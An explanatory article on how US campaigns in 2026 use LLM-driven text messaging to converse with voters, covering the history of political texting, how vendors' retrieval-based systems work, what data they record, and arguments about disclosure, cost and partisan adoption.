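# AI-generated text messages in US campaign voter outreach

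## What campaigns are doing, and how political texting worked before

AI texting is political outreach by text message in which a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes the replies to voters. A campaign sends a voter an opening message, and if the voter writes back, the LLM carries on the conversation. Some candidates and political groups in the United States began using it in the campaign for the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Kathryn Watson described the practice in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* four days before the vote.

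Watson opened with Ace Parsi, the Democratic candidate in West Virginia's 2nd District, who was running against the Republican congressman Riley Moore in a heavily Republican state. Parsi describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a legislative proposal to block new data centers that local people don't want. His campaign still uses chatbots to text voters, which he called probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He said the campaign puts great weight on "making sure that people feel seen and listened to", and that the chatbots were another tool for doing so. This fits his earlier campaigning. In the days before the primary, the reporter Derek Redd found him outside an early-voting site in Wheeling with a microphone, asking voters what concerned them. Parsi posted such interviews on social media.

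CBS News reports that a growing number of campaigns are trying the same thing because it lets them talk with far more voters than staff and volunteers can reach. They load the LLM with approved material (typically the candidate's biography, positions, record and event details) and instruct it on how to engage voters. Such a system can hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about, which is the only purpose Parsi has stated, and in some cases it also tries to change their minds.

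### Three uses of AI in campaign texts

The phrase "AI-powered texts" covers several arrangements, and on the voter's phone they all look alike.

The simplest way campaigns use an LLM is to draft texts. A staff member asks for several versions of a fundraising text, picks one and sends it. If the voter replies, either a person answers or the reply goes unanswered. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) gives the example of Quiller, a company building a fundraising platform meant to reduce the time campaigns spend producing emails and texts.

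An LLM can also help a volunteer reply to voters during a conversation. If a voter asks about property taxes, for example, the software proposes an answer, and the volunteer sends, edits or discards it. Some opponents of AI texting accept this use. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Josh Justice, the CEO of the texting company Peerly, says that campaigns can use AI to analyze data or guide volunteers, but that he does not think it is ethical to have generative AI communicate with voters.

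Justice objects to the LLM conducting the conversation itself, with no person approving each reply. The term "AI texting" covers only this arrangement. Convos, a startup that launched in 2025 as PubSent, sells this kind of texting. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, clients supply candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event information, which the company's AI agent uses to answer voters. Deseret News (2026) quoted co-founder Tom Carroll as saying that anyone who gets a text can write back to the number at any time for the rest of the campaign. A competing product, IONCandidate, came out in June 2026. According to Mitchell (2026), in *aKillion & Subtext launch AI texting tool for campaigns*, it replies in the candidate's voice and passes sensitive or complex exchanges to human staff.

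Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns in new technology, told Javaid that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the opening message, and the AI replies once the voter responds. This may not be true of every vendor, since Campaigns & Elections describes the Convos agent as sending the "starter texts" too.

Vendors stress the difference between drafting messages and conversing with voters. Andrew Missey, the other founder of Convos, argued in *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026) that campaigns never lacked the ability to write more messages. He says that texting 100,000 people is easy and that answering the thousands who write back is hard. He has a product to sell, but his description of the difficulty matches the history of campaign texting fairly well.

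### How campaign texting grew

Texting entered presidential politics as a way to collect phone numbers. *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (Scola, 2024) traces it to a rally that Barack Obama held with Oprah Winfrey in South Carolina during the 2008 primaries. Nearly 30,000 people were coming, too many for staff with clipboards to sign up at the gates, so speakers asked the crowd to text 62262, which spells OBAMA on a phone's keypad. The campaign kept the number of everyone who texted. In August 2008, it announced Joe Biden as Obama's running mate in a text to 2.9 million people. Obama's 2012 campaign then used texts to raise money.

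These were broadcasts, which sent the same message to a whole list. In peer-to-peer texting, which spread during the 2016 campaign, a person triggers each message through software that lines up the numbers. One volunteer can text thousands of voters and then talk individually with those who answer. Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign was the first to use it at scale, The Independent reported, on a platform called Hustle. Hustle's campaign clients multiplied over the next two years, and it soon had competitors. For his second presidential run, Sanders employed a director of texting and three organizers under that director, one of them for Spanish. By the time the Miami Herald published *Did you get a text from an unknown number?*, that campaign had already sent nearly nine times as many texts as his first campaign sent in the whole 2016 primary.

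The method had a legal advantage because federal rules were looser for texts sent by a person than for automated bulk texts. It was also cheaper than mail. Scola put the price of a simple text at about 1 cent, or 5 cents with a photo, compared with roughly 25 cents for a postcard and $1.50 for a glossy mailer. People also looked at texts, at a time when many had stopped answering calls from unknown numbers. Scola cites an estimate by the research firm eMarketer that recipients open 97 percent of texts within 15 minutes.

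The Center for Media Engagement's *Peer-to-Peer Texting and the 2020 U.S. Election* noted in October 2020 that campaigns were texting more to make up for COVID-19's limits on door-to-door outreach. Hustle (2020) said after the election that it had served over 1,500 campaigns and delivered more than 500 million messages. RoboKiller, which sells an app for blocking unwanted calls and texts, estimated that Americans received a total of about 257 million political texts in January 2020 and over 5 billion that October, according to AllOnGeorgia.

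The volume of political texts has grown with each election. Robokiller estimated 15 billion for 2022, 158 percent more than in 2021, and attributed the growth to peer-to-peer texting, since messages from the five- and six-digit numbers used for broadcasts had fallen by 82 percent. For 2024, the texting company RumbleUp predicted around 25 billion through Election Day, according to NewsNation's *How to fight back against political texts*. A month before the 2026 vote, *Political texts are surging in 2026* (Mesmer, 2026) again put the number in the tens of billions, and *Political text messages* (Mesmer, 2026) reported record volumes the day before the election. None of these figures is an official count, and the firms behind those for 2020, 2022 and 2024 sell either texting or protection from it, so the trend is more reliable than any single total.

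### Fatigue and phone filters

As campaigns sent more texts, they mostly stopped conversing with the people who received them. In September 2024, Scola ran a small test by signing up for messages from Jon Tester, a Democratic senator from Montana in a close race. One of the first texts called Tester the Senate's only working dirt farmer. When she asked what a dirt farmer was, an automatic reply said her response had been received. She got the same reply when she asked about immigration, Bitcoin and student debt. Over one week, she received 37 requests for money. This is only one reporter's experience with one campaign, but it shows the problem AI texting companies set out to solve. Peer-to-peer software had made it easy to send voters questions, but a person still had to take the time to answer any questions voters sent back.

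Voters also lost patience with the texts, some more than others. *Ping! Americans are getting showered 'all day, every day'* (Woodward, Amy and Cooper, 2024) reports interviews with people at rallies for both candidates in the last days of the 2024 presidential race. One Harris supporter in Georgia got about a dozen texts a day and said they had become "background noise". Another deleted them unread. A third said she answered every one, and had donated after a text about an ice cream flavor. These people were keen enough to attend a rally or volunteer, so the general public is probably less tolerant. Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that the data show political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

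Opting out of political texts is difficult. Replying "stop" should remove a person from one sender's list, but the parties buy data to build voter files that include cell phone numbers. Drusch (2026) explains in *‘There’s no way to stop them’* that the number stays in the file, where later campaigns and outside groups find it again. Some senders also start texting from a new number after a person opts out, which Scola says the industry calls "snowshoeing".

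In 2025 Apple gave people another defense when it announced that iOS 26, its new iPhone software, would let users move texts from unknown numbers into a separate list. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, warned that it could lose $25 million in fundraising revenue, according to Daring Fireball's *Republican Election Group Is Attempting to Organize Against Text Message Filtering* (2025). Another worry, described in Campaigns & Elections' *What Apple’s New iOS Means for Digital Outreach*, was that filtered texts would not trigger notifications, so voters would see them only if they looked for them.

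The change was milder than campaigners feared. AppleInsider's *To no one's surprise, politicians are wrong about iOS 26 message filtering* pointed out that iPhones had offered a filter for unknown senders since 2019. According to Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone*, the new setting is off by default, except for people who had already switched on the old one. Six months after the release, Nicole Schlinger, whose company CampaignHQ runs calls and texts for Republicans, wrote in Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts* that reply rates (the share of people texted who write back) and opt-outs were in line with earlier benchmarks. This is weak evidence that filtering made no difference, because Schlinger has a commercial interest in the answer and gives percentages only for phone calls, not for texts.

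Apple's filter favors texts that start a conversation, because it exempts any sender to whom the user has replied at least three times. A voter who replies that often to a campaign's chatbot will keep seeing its messages in the main list, even with the filter on. Fundraising texts that ask only for a tap on a link don't qualify the sender for this exemption.

### The "Ashley" phone calls

AI had held conversations with voters by phone before. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Harrisburg City Council member seeking the Democratic nomination for a US House seat in Pennsylvania, began using Ashley, an AI caller built by the companies Civox and Conversation Labs. The companies said hers was the first campaign in the world to place interactive AI calls that adapt to each recipient, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world*. Ashley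 made thousands of calls to likely primary voters within days.

Ashley, an AI caller, already had most of the features that vendors now sell in text form. It answered questions about the candidate's platform and, when it had no answer, offered to put voters in touch with a real person. Staff could read the transcripts for common themes. It also told people that it was an AI and that it was recording the call. Daniels said Ashley made reaching voters much more affordable for candidates without large donors. Neither she nor Civox would disclose the price, but Civox said it was well below that of paid human callers and above that of ordinary robocalls. According to infonews.ca, Ashley combined more than 20 AI models and could speak over 20 languages, which appealed to the campaign because the district has many refugees.

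### How many campaigns use it

Nobody publishes a count of the campaigns that use AI texting. The best figures come from vendors, who gave them to Javaid in July 2026. Convos had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It was aiming for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number. Vector Political, another vendor, had sent 2.5 million texts since the start of the year. The head of aKillion, one of the two companies behind IONCandidate, said that many of his clients were running for office but gave no number. These figures predate the last months of the campaign, when political texting is heaviest, so the final totals will probably be much higher.

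Even so, AI texting looks like a small part of political texting. If Americans received 20 billion political texts in 2026, a cautious reading of "tens of billions", Vector's total by July would be about one in 8,000 of them. Dozens of firms that size would together account for less than one percent.

Clients prefer to stay unnamed, which makes the practice hard to observe from outside. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told Javaid that some candidates want to protect their "secret sauce", and that how the public will judge the tool is also "very muddy". The candidates who talk to reporters are a poor sample of those who use the technology. Experts told Javaid that Republicans have been adopting AI faster than Democrats, yet Parsi and Daniels, who both spoke openly about using it, are Democrats.

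### Persuasion, mobilization and how researchers measure them

A campaign may text voters to persuade them, which means changing whom or what they support, or to mobilize them, which means getting people who already support a side to vote. Public records in the United States show whether a person voted but not for whom, so researchers can check mobilization against those records but generally have to survey people to measure persuasion.

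Comparing voters who chatted with a campaign's AI to voters who ignored its text reveals very little about whether the AI persuaded anyone, because people who reply may have liked the candidate more to begin with. Researchers avoid this problem by dividing participants at random and sending the persuasive message to only one group. Since chance decided who got the message, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and the group that didn't get it, called the control group, shows what would have happened without the message.

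The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, in percentage points. If 46 percent of those who got the message support the candidate and 43 percent of the control group do, the effect is 3 points. Because this is an average, it could mean that the message won over three people in every hundred, or that it won over five and turned two against the candidate. Some studies instead ask people to rate a candidate or a policy from 0 to 100. In those studies, an effect of 3 points means that the average rating rose by 3, which may not change any votes.

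The average effect also depends on whom it includes. If a campaign texts 10,000 people, 500 of them have a conversation with an AI, and those conversations raise support for the candidate by 3 points, the candidate gains 15 supporters. Averaged over everyone the campaign texted, the effect is 0.15 points.

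## How an AI texting system works

An AI texting system connects an LLM to tools that campaigns already had, mainly a voter file and a texting platform. The parts around the LLM determine who gets a text, which facts the LLM can use, and what the campaign keeps afterward. Vendors describe their products mostly in announcements and interviews, so outsiders have to infer some details from how LLM software usually works.

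### Before the first text

A campaign starts with its voter file, which builds on public registration and turnout records, and filters it for the people it wants to reach. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a Democratic-aligned political action committee called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to text voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the texts went to more than 1.1 million people the group had identified as "undecided". Public records don't label voters as undecided, and Wisconsin doesn't register voters by party. A list of undecided voters has to come from surveys, earlier contacts or a statistical prediction, and some people on it will already have made up their minds.

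The client then supplies the approved material. Carroll calls this material an "AI knowledge base" and says it is meant to keep information accurate and messages consistent, according to Digital Politics with Karen Jagoda's *Using AI-Powered Text Messaging Platform to Scale Interactive Voter Engagement* (2026). Whoever pays for the texts controls the material, and that may not be the candidate. In Wisconsin, the committee Defend Our Courts supplied it, so voters who asked about Taylor's record got the committee's account. A spokesperson for Taylor told Wisconsin Public Radio that her campaign couldn't control what outside groups did.

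Someone at the vendor or the campaign also writes instructions for the LLM in ordinary language, and the software sends them to the model with every message from a voter. The instructions set the tone (for example, friendly and under 300 characters), the goal (find out what the voter cares about, then invite her to an event) and the limits (don't discuss the opponent's family, don't answer what the approved material doesn't cover). These examples are hypothetical, since vendors don't seem to publish their real instructions.

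In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Carroll tells Javaid that the era of the long political text is over. Convos has its bots say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. The consulting firm MFStrategies offers its clients the Convos product under its old name, PubSent. The firm's *The Impact* lists donating, signing up for an event, volunteering and voting as the actions the conversation should lead to. Missey advises campaigns not to ask for any of these in the first message. He argues that after a few exchanges, the request feels like a natural next step instead of a cold ask.

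The opening message then goes out. In one of the Wisconsin texts, the sender asked whether the voter had any questions about Taylor's record and introduced itself as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions".

### When a voter replies

Voters' replies vary a lot, so the software has to classify each message before answering it. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political SMS Solved Scale. But Not Replies*, Carroll describes one voter asking for a polling location, another challenging a policy, and another asking to be left alone without using any of the standard opt-out keywords. Occasionally, a reply raises a safety concern.

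An AI texting system should check for opt-out requests first, because a cheerful answer to someone who has just asked for no more texts is annoying and a legal risk. A simple filter catches "STOP" but misses "take me off your list". Missey told Campaigns & Elections that Convos recognizes such requests from context. The texting company CallHub recommends a setting in its own AI add-on that automatically unsubscribes people who write things like "Remove me" or "Please stop messaging me", according to its *Elevate Peer to Peer Texting Campaigns*. Campaigns can switch this off and leave opt-outs to their texters, but CallHub warns against doing so unless they have a reliable process of their own.

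General customer-service software handles opt-outs similarly. Google Cloud's *Consumer privacy* describes a product in which an opt-out immediately ends the chat and adds the number to a do-not-contact list. Staff who later try to contact the number see an error message. The person can opt back in by texting START.

Some conversations should go to a human. IONCandidate, which the texting company Subtext built with aKillion, passes "sensitive or complex" conversations to staff, but Subtext doesn't define those terms. It also advertises the product as requiring no manual oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the handoff because somebody has to be there to take over. Convos puts urgent conversations first, according to the podcast Tech Talks Daily (2026). CallHub lets a campaign choose whether the software unsubscribes the sender of an abusive message, passes the conversation to a moderator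 or leaves it for the texter.

For the remaining messages, the system has to find the relevant facts. If the approved material is only a few pages long, the software can send all of it to the LLM with each message. For larger collections, developers commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches the documents and the LLM then answers from the results.

The search usually compares meaning rather than exact words. The software splits the documents into short passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the voter's message the same way and compares the lists. A common measure treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Even if the candidate's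 property tax plan never uses the word "bill", a question about a tax bill might score 0.8 against the plan and 0.2 against her biography.

The software combines the few highest-scoring passages with the instructions, the conversation so far and the voter's new message. The LLM writes its reply from this combined text, called the prompt. An LLM does not retain the conversation between replies, so the software stores it and sends it again each time. This storage also lets a voter text the same number weeks later and continue the conversation.

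Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, used retrieval in a research chatbot that informs voters. She told Macdonald (2026) that retrieval avoids misinformation by grounding the answers in party platforms, speeches and voter guides. But retrieval doesn't rule out misinformation, because the search can return the wrong passage and the LLM can add a detail that no passage contains. Convos uses "multiple validation checks" to reduce misinformation, according to Tech Talks Daily, but the details aren't public. In one common check, a second LLM compares the draft with the retrieved passages and blocks any claim the passages don't support.

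All of this takes seconds. Carroll told NPR that voters hear back within 30 seconds, in any language.

### What the campaign records about each voter

Each exchange also produces data. MFStrategies says the Convos software tags every reply for sentiment, topic and level of support for the candidate, and shows which voters need a follow-up from a person. CallHub records each conversation's topic, such as a polling location, separately from its outcome, such as a request for more information, and lets a campaign define up to five outcomes.

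Campaigns can add up the tags from thousands of conversations to see which subjects worry voters. Carroll told Deseret News that Convos gives campaigns detailed information on the most common questions and frustrations. Campaigns can also link the data to individual voters. Subtext says that IONCandidate captures every exchange, adds it to the voter's file, and uses it to group voters by what they said instead of by demographic guesses. A campaign can then send an October text about property taxes to someone who complained about them in June.

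Text transcripts make a voter's record more personal than the voter file used to be. Along with registration data showing that a person voted in 2022, the record may include a text in which she mentioned losing her job in May while asking about something else. Unsubscribing stops the texts but doesn't by itself delete what she has already written.

The tags are also less reliable than they look. A volunteer at the door can ask people directly whom they support, but software that infers support from two or three short texts will sometimes be wrong. It might, for example, classify a loyal supporter as an opponent because she sent an angry message about taxes. If the campaign then drops her from the list of people it reminds to vote, it may lose her vote. The data also cover only the people who chose to write back, about 1 percent of those texted in Wisconsin, whereas a pollster tries to reach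 a representative sample. In the Subtext announcement, aKillion's chief executive, Aaron Sheeks, calls the information "real polling data."

### An invented exchange

Maria Ruiz, Dana and their messages in this example are invented. Ruiz is running for a state legislature, and her campaign uses a virtual assistant that answers using her approved material. Dana is a voter in Ruiz's district.

| Step | What Dana sees | What the system records |
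| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Nothing | Dana is 41, voted in two of the last four elections, and has no known preference |
| Opening message | A text from an unknown number, introducing Ruiz's virtual assistant and asking which local issue matters most to her | Time sent and version of the message |
| First reply | Her own text: her property tax went up $300, she lost her job in May, and what would Ruiz do about it? | The full text. Opt-out: no. Topics: property tax, jobs. Mood: frustrated |
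| Search and answer | Ruiz wants to freeze property taxes for homeowners over 65. Would that help anyone in Dana's household? | The answer and the two passages behind it |
| Hard case | She asks if schools would lose money under the freeze. The assistant tells her it has no answer from the campaign and that a staff member will text her | A flag for staff, and a note that the approved material has a gap |
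| Handoff | The next morning, a staff member gives his name and explains how Ruiz would pay for the freeze | The human reply. Staff add a passage on school funding to the approved material |
| Opt-out | Dana thanks him and asks the campaign to leave her alone now. She gets one confirmation | Number on the do-not-contact list. Topics: property tax, jobs, schools. Support: leaning toward Ruiz |

The last tag is a guess. Dana said thank you, and nothing in her texts shows how she will vote.

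### What vendors mean by "trained on"

When Ruiz's staff added the passage on school funding, they changed what the assistant could answer without changing the LLM. Vendors' descriptions tend to leave unclear whether a campaign's material changes the LLM itself. Subtext says that the IONCandidate persona is "trained on" the campaign's platform, voting record and approved messaging, whereas Mitchell, covering the same launch, described the persona as "built from" them. Deseret News describes Convos's models as "trained entirely on" a candidate's website, past remarks or favorite talking points.

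Training an LLM means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word. Software runs text through the model, measures how far its predictions were from the words that came next, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developers of a large model repeat this over trillions of words. Another company can later fine-tune the model by continuing the process on a smaller collection of text, such as a politician's speeches.

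Giving an existing model documents to answer from does not change the model. The documents are part of the prompt and affect only the reply the model is writing. With different documents and instructions, the same LLM could answer for a Republican candidate in one conversation and for her Democratic opponent in the next.

Supplying facts in documents, rather than through fine-tuning, is most useful when the facts change. If a county moves a polling place the day before the election, staff can correct one line in the documents and the next reply will draw on the new address. A fine-tuned model would need more training and might still give the old address afterward. Documents also make errors easier to trace, because the software can log which passages it used for each answer.

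When vendors say their AI is "trained on" certain material, they most likely mean that it is supplied with documents. Convos refers to a "knowledge base", the usual term for a collection that software searches. In Wisconsin, the company's AI also covered election details that voters asked about, in an effort that lasted less than three weeks, according to Deseret News. Adding a page to a collection is a much easier way to keep up with voters' questions than retraining a model. Fine-tuning would make more sense for style, such as making replies sound like a particular candidate. aKillion may do some fine-tuning for IONCandidate, but its public statements don't make clear whether it does.

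Subtext also promises that the targeting and engagement get "smarter" with more conversations. The company says it adds every exchange to the voter file, so the improvement may come from the campaign having more data for choosing whom to text and about what, rather than from the LLM learning from voters.

### Whether Convos differs from a generative chatbot

Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos differs from generative chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini. The station paraphrased Carroll as saying that those chatbots use LLMs to create new content, while Convos relies solely on data from its client. However, CBS News reported that AI texting agents in general run on LLMs.

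CallHub's Elevate add-on uses AI to choose from replies that a campaign has written in advance. The AI matches each incoming message to the most suitable reply, and CallHub says Elevate never writes new ones. By default, a person reviews the suggestion before sending it, but CallHub is also testing an option that sends the reply automatically when the AI is highly confident of the match.

Convos doesn't fit that description, because Carroll himself says it answers any question about the campaign, in any language. A candidate's website and talking points might come to a few tens of thousands of words, most of them in English. Nobody could train a model on that alone to write fluent English, let alone Spanish or Hmong. The ability has to come from an LLM, which had already learned from an enormous amount of other text. The validation checks also suggest an LLM, since a product that could send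 only approved sentences would need them much less.

Carroll's claim therefore makes sense as a description of where Convos gets its facts, but not of what kind of AI writes the texts. Anyone can set up something similar by pasting a document into ChatGPT and asking it to answer only from that document. The restriction is useful, but it works through instructions and checks, which leave the LLM's general knowledge in its parameters. If a voter asks how Taylor's opponent ruled in some case and the approved material doesn't cover it, the model may still answer from what it learned in training, and the answer may be wrong.

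### A virtual assistant or the candidate's voice

The products differ most clearly in who appears to be texting. In Wisconsin, Convos's software introduced itself as a virtual assistant and referred to Taylor by name. IONCandidate replies in the candidate's voice, using what Subtext calls a "candidate persona".

An assistant would answer the invented tax question by writing that Ruiz supports a freeze for homeowners over 65, while a persona might write "I support a freeze". Both replies can draw on the same passage, but the persona's is a first-person statement that Ruiz never made. If the LLM gets a detail wrong in that statement, the voter has what looks like a false promise from Ruiz herself. A campaign can more easily correct an assistant's error as a software mistake. The assistant's voice also suits outside groups like Defend Our Courts, which cannot credibly speak as a candidate whose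 campaign they don't run.

An AI system that texts in the candidate's voice can still identify itself as an AI. Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the opening message, according to Campaigns & Elections. Subtext promises "authentic dialogue" in its launch announcement but doesn't mention disclosure there.

Vector Political has revealed the least about its design. It specializes in generative-AI texting, and its partner Marty Santalucia told NPR that some people talk to its agent for hours. Saved replies could hardly sustain a conversation that long, so the agent presumably writes its own. The company has not disclosed whether the agent speaks as an assistant or as the candidate, where its answers come from, or what it stores about each voter.

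Judging by their announcements and interviews, the makers of the three products haven't said publicly which LLMs they use. aKillion may not use a single model, since NPR describes the company as letting people run their own LLMs or bots. That could mean that each client picks a model, or only that each client sets up its own bot on a model aKillion has chosen. LLMs differ in how often they make things up and how closely they follow instructions, so a researcher who doesn't know which model a product uses can't estimate its reliability from tests of that model and has to text the product itself.

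## Why some campaigns and vendors use it

Most people who argue publicly for AI texting sell it. Tom Carroll and Andrew Missey founded Convos, Marty Santalucia is a partner at Vector Political, and Aaron Sheeks runs aKillion. Eric Wilson has no texting product, but he directs the Center for Campaign Innovation, a nonprofit that promotes new tools to campaigns on the right. A few writers and academics who don't sell such tools have made parts of the same case. The arguments depend on different facts, so one can be wrong without affecting the others.

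### An answer to the voter's own question

In his article for Campaigns & Elections, Carroll says a few staff members can handle the early replies to a campaign's texts, but hundreds of replies soon become thousands and the campaign shifts from outreach to "triage". He thinks adding people doesn't always help because the work is so uneven, with some voters needing a simple fact and others a careful answer. In a heated race, he says, a rushed reply can do more damage than silence.

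An LLM has no such backlog. Carroll told Javaid that Convos offers campaigns "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", replying within seconds in the voter's language and addressing the question directly. Without AI, a voter who works nights, speaks mainly Spanish and asks on a Sunday evening what a candidate would do about rent would probably get no answer. Scola, similarly, got only automatic acknowledgments from Jon Tester's campaign. This is why Carroll can describe Convos to Deseret News as "just as much a tool for the voter".

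Speed matters most when many people are still deciding. Joe Bachman, a co-founder of Defend Our Courts, told Wisconsin Public Radio that he turned to Convos after seeing that, less than two months before the election, most Wisconsin residents didn't know whom they would vote for. He wanted to invite them to a conversation and give them the information they needed. According to Subtext, campaigns also had less time to inform people in 2026 because of redistricting, relocated polling sites and changing voter rolls.

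All of this depends on the answers being correct. A voter who gets the wrong polling place in 30 seconds is worse off than one who gets no reply and looks it up. It also depends on voters having questions they want to ask a campaign. In Wisconsin, about 99 percent of people who received a text didn't reply.

### Listening to more voters than staff can reach

Santalucia puts more weight on what the campaign learns. By July 2026, Vector had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, and he told Javaid that "we're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". If each conversation took a person five minutes, 25,000 of them would take about a year of full-time work, far more than a state legislative candidate with two employees could manage. A presidential campaign with thousands of volunteers could do it in a weekend, so his claim is more convincing for small campaigns than for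 campaigns in general.

The content of the conversations may matter more than their number. Pollsters ask everyone the same questions, but a voter can text about something the campaign hadn't thought to ask about, such as a closed bridge. Carroll (2026), in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, argues that direct questions and dialogue give campaigns insight that no mass channel can provide.

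The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, neither of whom sells campaign software, make a more ambitious version of this argument. In *AI and Voter Engagement* (Schneier on Security, 2025), they cite a vendor for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign who predicted at the time that people would come to expect "a two-way relationship" with politicians. Obama's team collected public comments in an online "Citizen's Briefing Book" and later built a petition site, but Schneier and Sanders think no American candidate has yet achieved such a relationship with voters on a large scale.

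They consider Takahiro Anno in Japan the closest anyone has come. When Anno ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent in 2024, his AI avatar answered 8,600 questions from the public during a 17-day YouTube livestream. He also revised his manifesto using hundreds of comments on it. He came fifth out of 56 candidates, and later founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament.

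Anno changed his platform in response to what people told him, while American campaigns, according to Javaid, use what their bots learn to shape future messaging. A candidate who hears from 500 people about property taxes could rewrite her tax plan, or keep it and mention taxes in more of her ads. Public accounts of AI texting don't seem to include a candidate who changed a position because of it. Even a candidate who wants to respond to voters could be misled if the people who reply differ from those who don't, or if the software records their meaning incorrectly.

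### Doing more with less

Wilson's main argument, as he told Javaid, is that generative AI "helps campaigns do more with less". Sheeks describes his product to campaigns as a "trained AI employee" that can discuss police reform, education or taxes with voters. A campaign that can't afford a texting staff could use it to answer replies it would otherwise ignore.

Schneier and Sanders expected AI to matter most for challengers in seats that are safe for the incumbent. According to Schneier on Security, such candidates see AI as useful in itself and as a way to get their race into the headlines. Ace Parsi, whose chatbots got him into the opening of a national news story, fits this description well. So does Shamaine Daniels, who lost to the Republican congressman Scott Perry by less than 10 points in 2022 and was running again (The Japan Times, 2023). Inquirer's *Meet Ashley, the world's first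 AI political campaign caller* describes her as an underdog for whom the AI caller levels the playing field.

The benefit might be larger still in races that attract no consultants. In UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), Louis DeSipio, a political scientist at the university, suggested that AI could help people who don't know their district decide whether to run for school board or city council. He was discussing AI for understanding voters, not texting them, but these campaigns are short of staff for both tasks.

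The argument for AI texting holds only if a conversation with an AI costs less than one with a person, including what the campaign pays for phone numbers, texts and software. If the aim is to help small campaigns compete with large ones, small campaigns must also gain more from it. This is doubtful, because a rich campaign can buy the same product and text ten times as many people.

Larger organizations also use AI, so AI texting can give a small campaign a new ability and still leave it as far behind its opponent as before. For *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade group, surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026. Of those at firms with more than 25 employees, 61 percent said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14 percent at firms with five or fewer. The biggest documented use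 of AI texting also came from a well-funded group. Defend Our Courts, which was behind the Wisconsin texts, had raised $5 million for a judicial race in Pennsylvania a year earlier, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

### A conversation instead of a broadcast

Missey told Campaigns & Elections that the usual political text is a "big block of information followed by a link". Such a message asks the voter for a click or a donation and gives her no real way to respond. Sheeks says his goal is to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter". In a conversation, she can choose the subject and challenge an answer she doesn't like.

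This is partly a moral argument for treating voters as people with questions rather than as numbers on a list. It could be right even if the conversations never changed a vote. Vendors also make a practical version of the argument. Carroll warns that repetitive, badly timed or misleading texts can drive away people who already supported the candidate.

The founders of Convos accept that a conversation shows a voter little respect if the voter is wrong about who is on the other end. Carroll told Deseret News that the personalized approach will work only if campaigns are open about using AI instead of volunteers, but many campaigns may not be. Anchor Change, a newsletter by the consultant Katie Harbath, surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May 2026. Of those who used AI for material that voters see, 12 percent said they always disclosed it, and 31 percent either didn't disclose it or hadn't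 decided. The question covered ads and images as well as chatbots, so disclosure could be more or less common in text conversations.

Even with disclosure, the argument depends on how voters react. Some may appreciate a prompt answer from software, while others may conclude that the campaign didn't think they were worth a person's time.

### Republicans, Democrats and AI

Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, according to reports from the spring and summer of 2026. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* described Republican strategists using it to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for trends. Many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. Larry Huynh, a Democratic strategist, said that many Democrats used AI but that he saw less skepticism about it among Republicans.

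The AAPC survey supports this, but Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* gives a more complicated picture. Greenwood (2026) reports in *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* that Wilson helped run the Anchor Change survey.

| Share of campaign professionals who | Republicans | Democrats | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI daily for work in 2025 | 44% | 28% | AAPC |
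| Used AI daily for work in 2026 | 64% | 49% | AAPC |
| Expect AI's future effect on campaigns to be positive | 59% | 27% | AAPC |
| Use AI to make images, video or audio | 61% | 25% | Anchor Change |
| Have a formal AI policy | 10% | 32% | Anchor Change |
| Worry about a backlash from voters | 52% | 61% | Anchor Change |
| Think AI will be essential within one or two election cycles | 65% | 86% | Anchor Change |

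AAPC surveyed fewer than 100 consultants from each party, so a 15-point difference in daily use is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. But AAPC found almost the same difference a year earlier, so it is probably real. The Anchor Change numbers are much less reliable because that survey had only about 30 people from each party. If three of them had answered differently, the gap in worry about backlash would disappear.

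Wilson told Javaid he thinks AI is harder for Democrats to embrace because of the two main political debates about it, over its environmental footprint and its effect on workers and unions. "We just don't have that on the right," he said. Santalucia told Javaid that Democratic campaigns are more hesitant about new technology, while Republican ones are keener to experiment.

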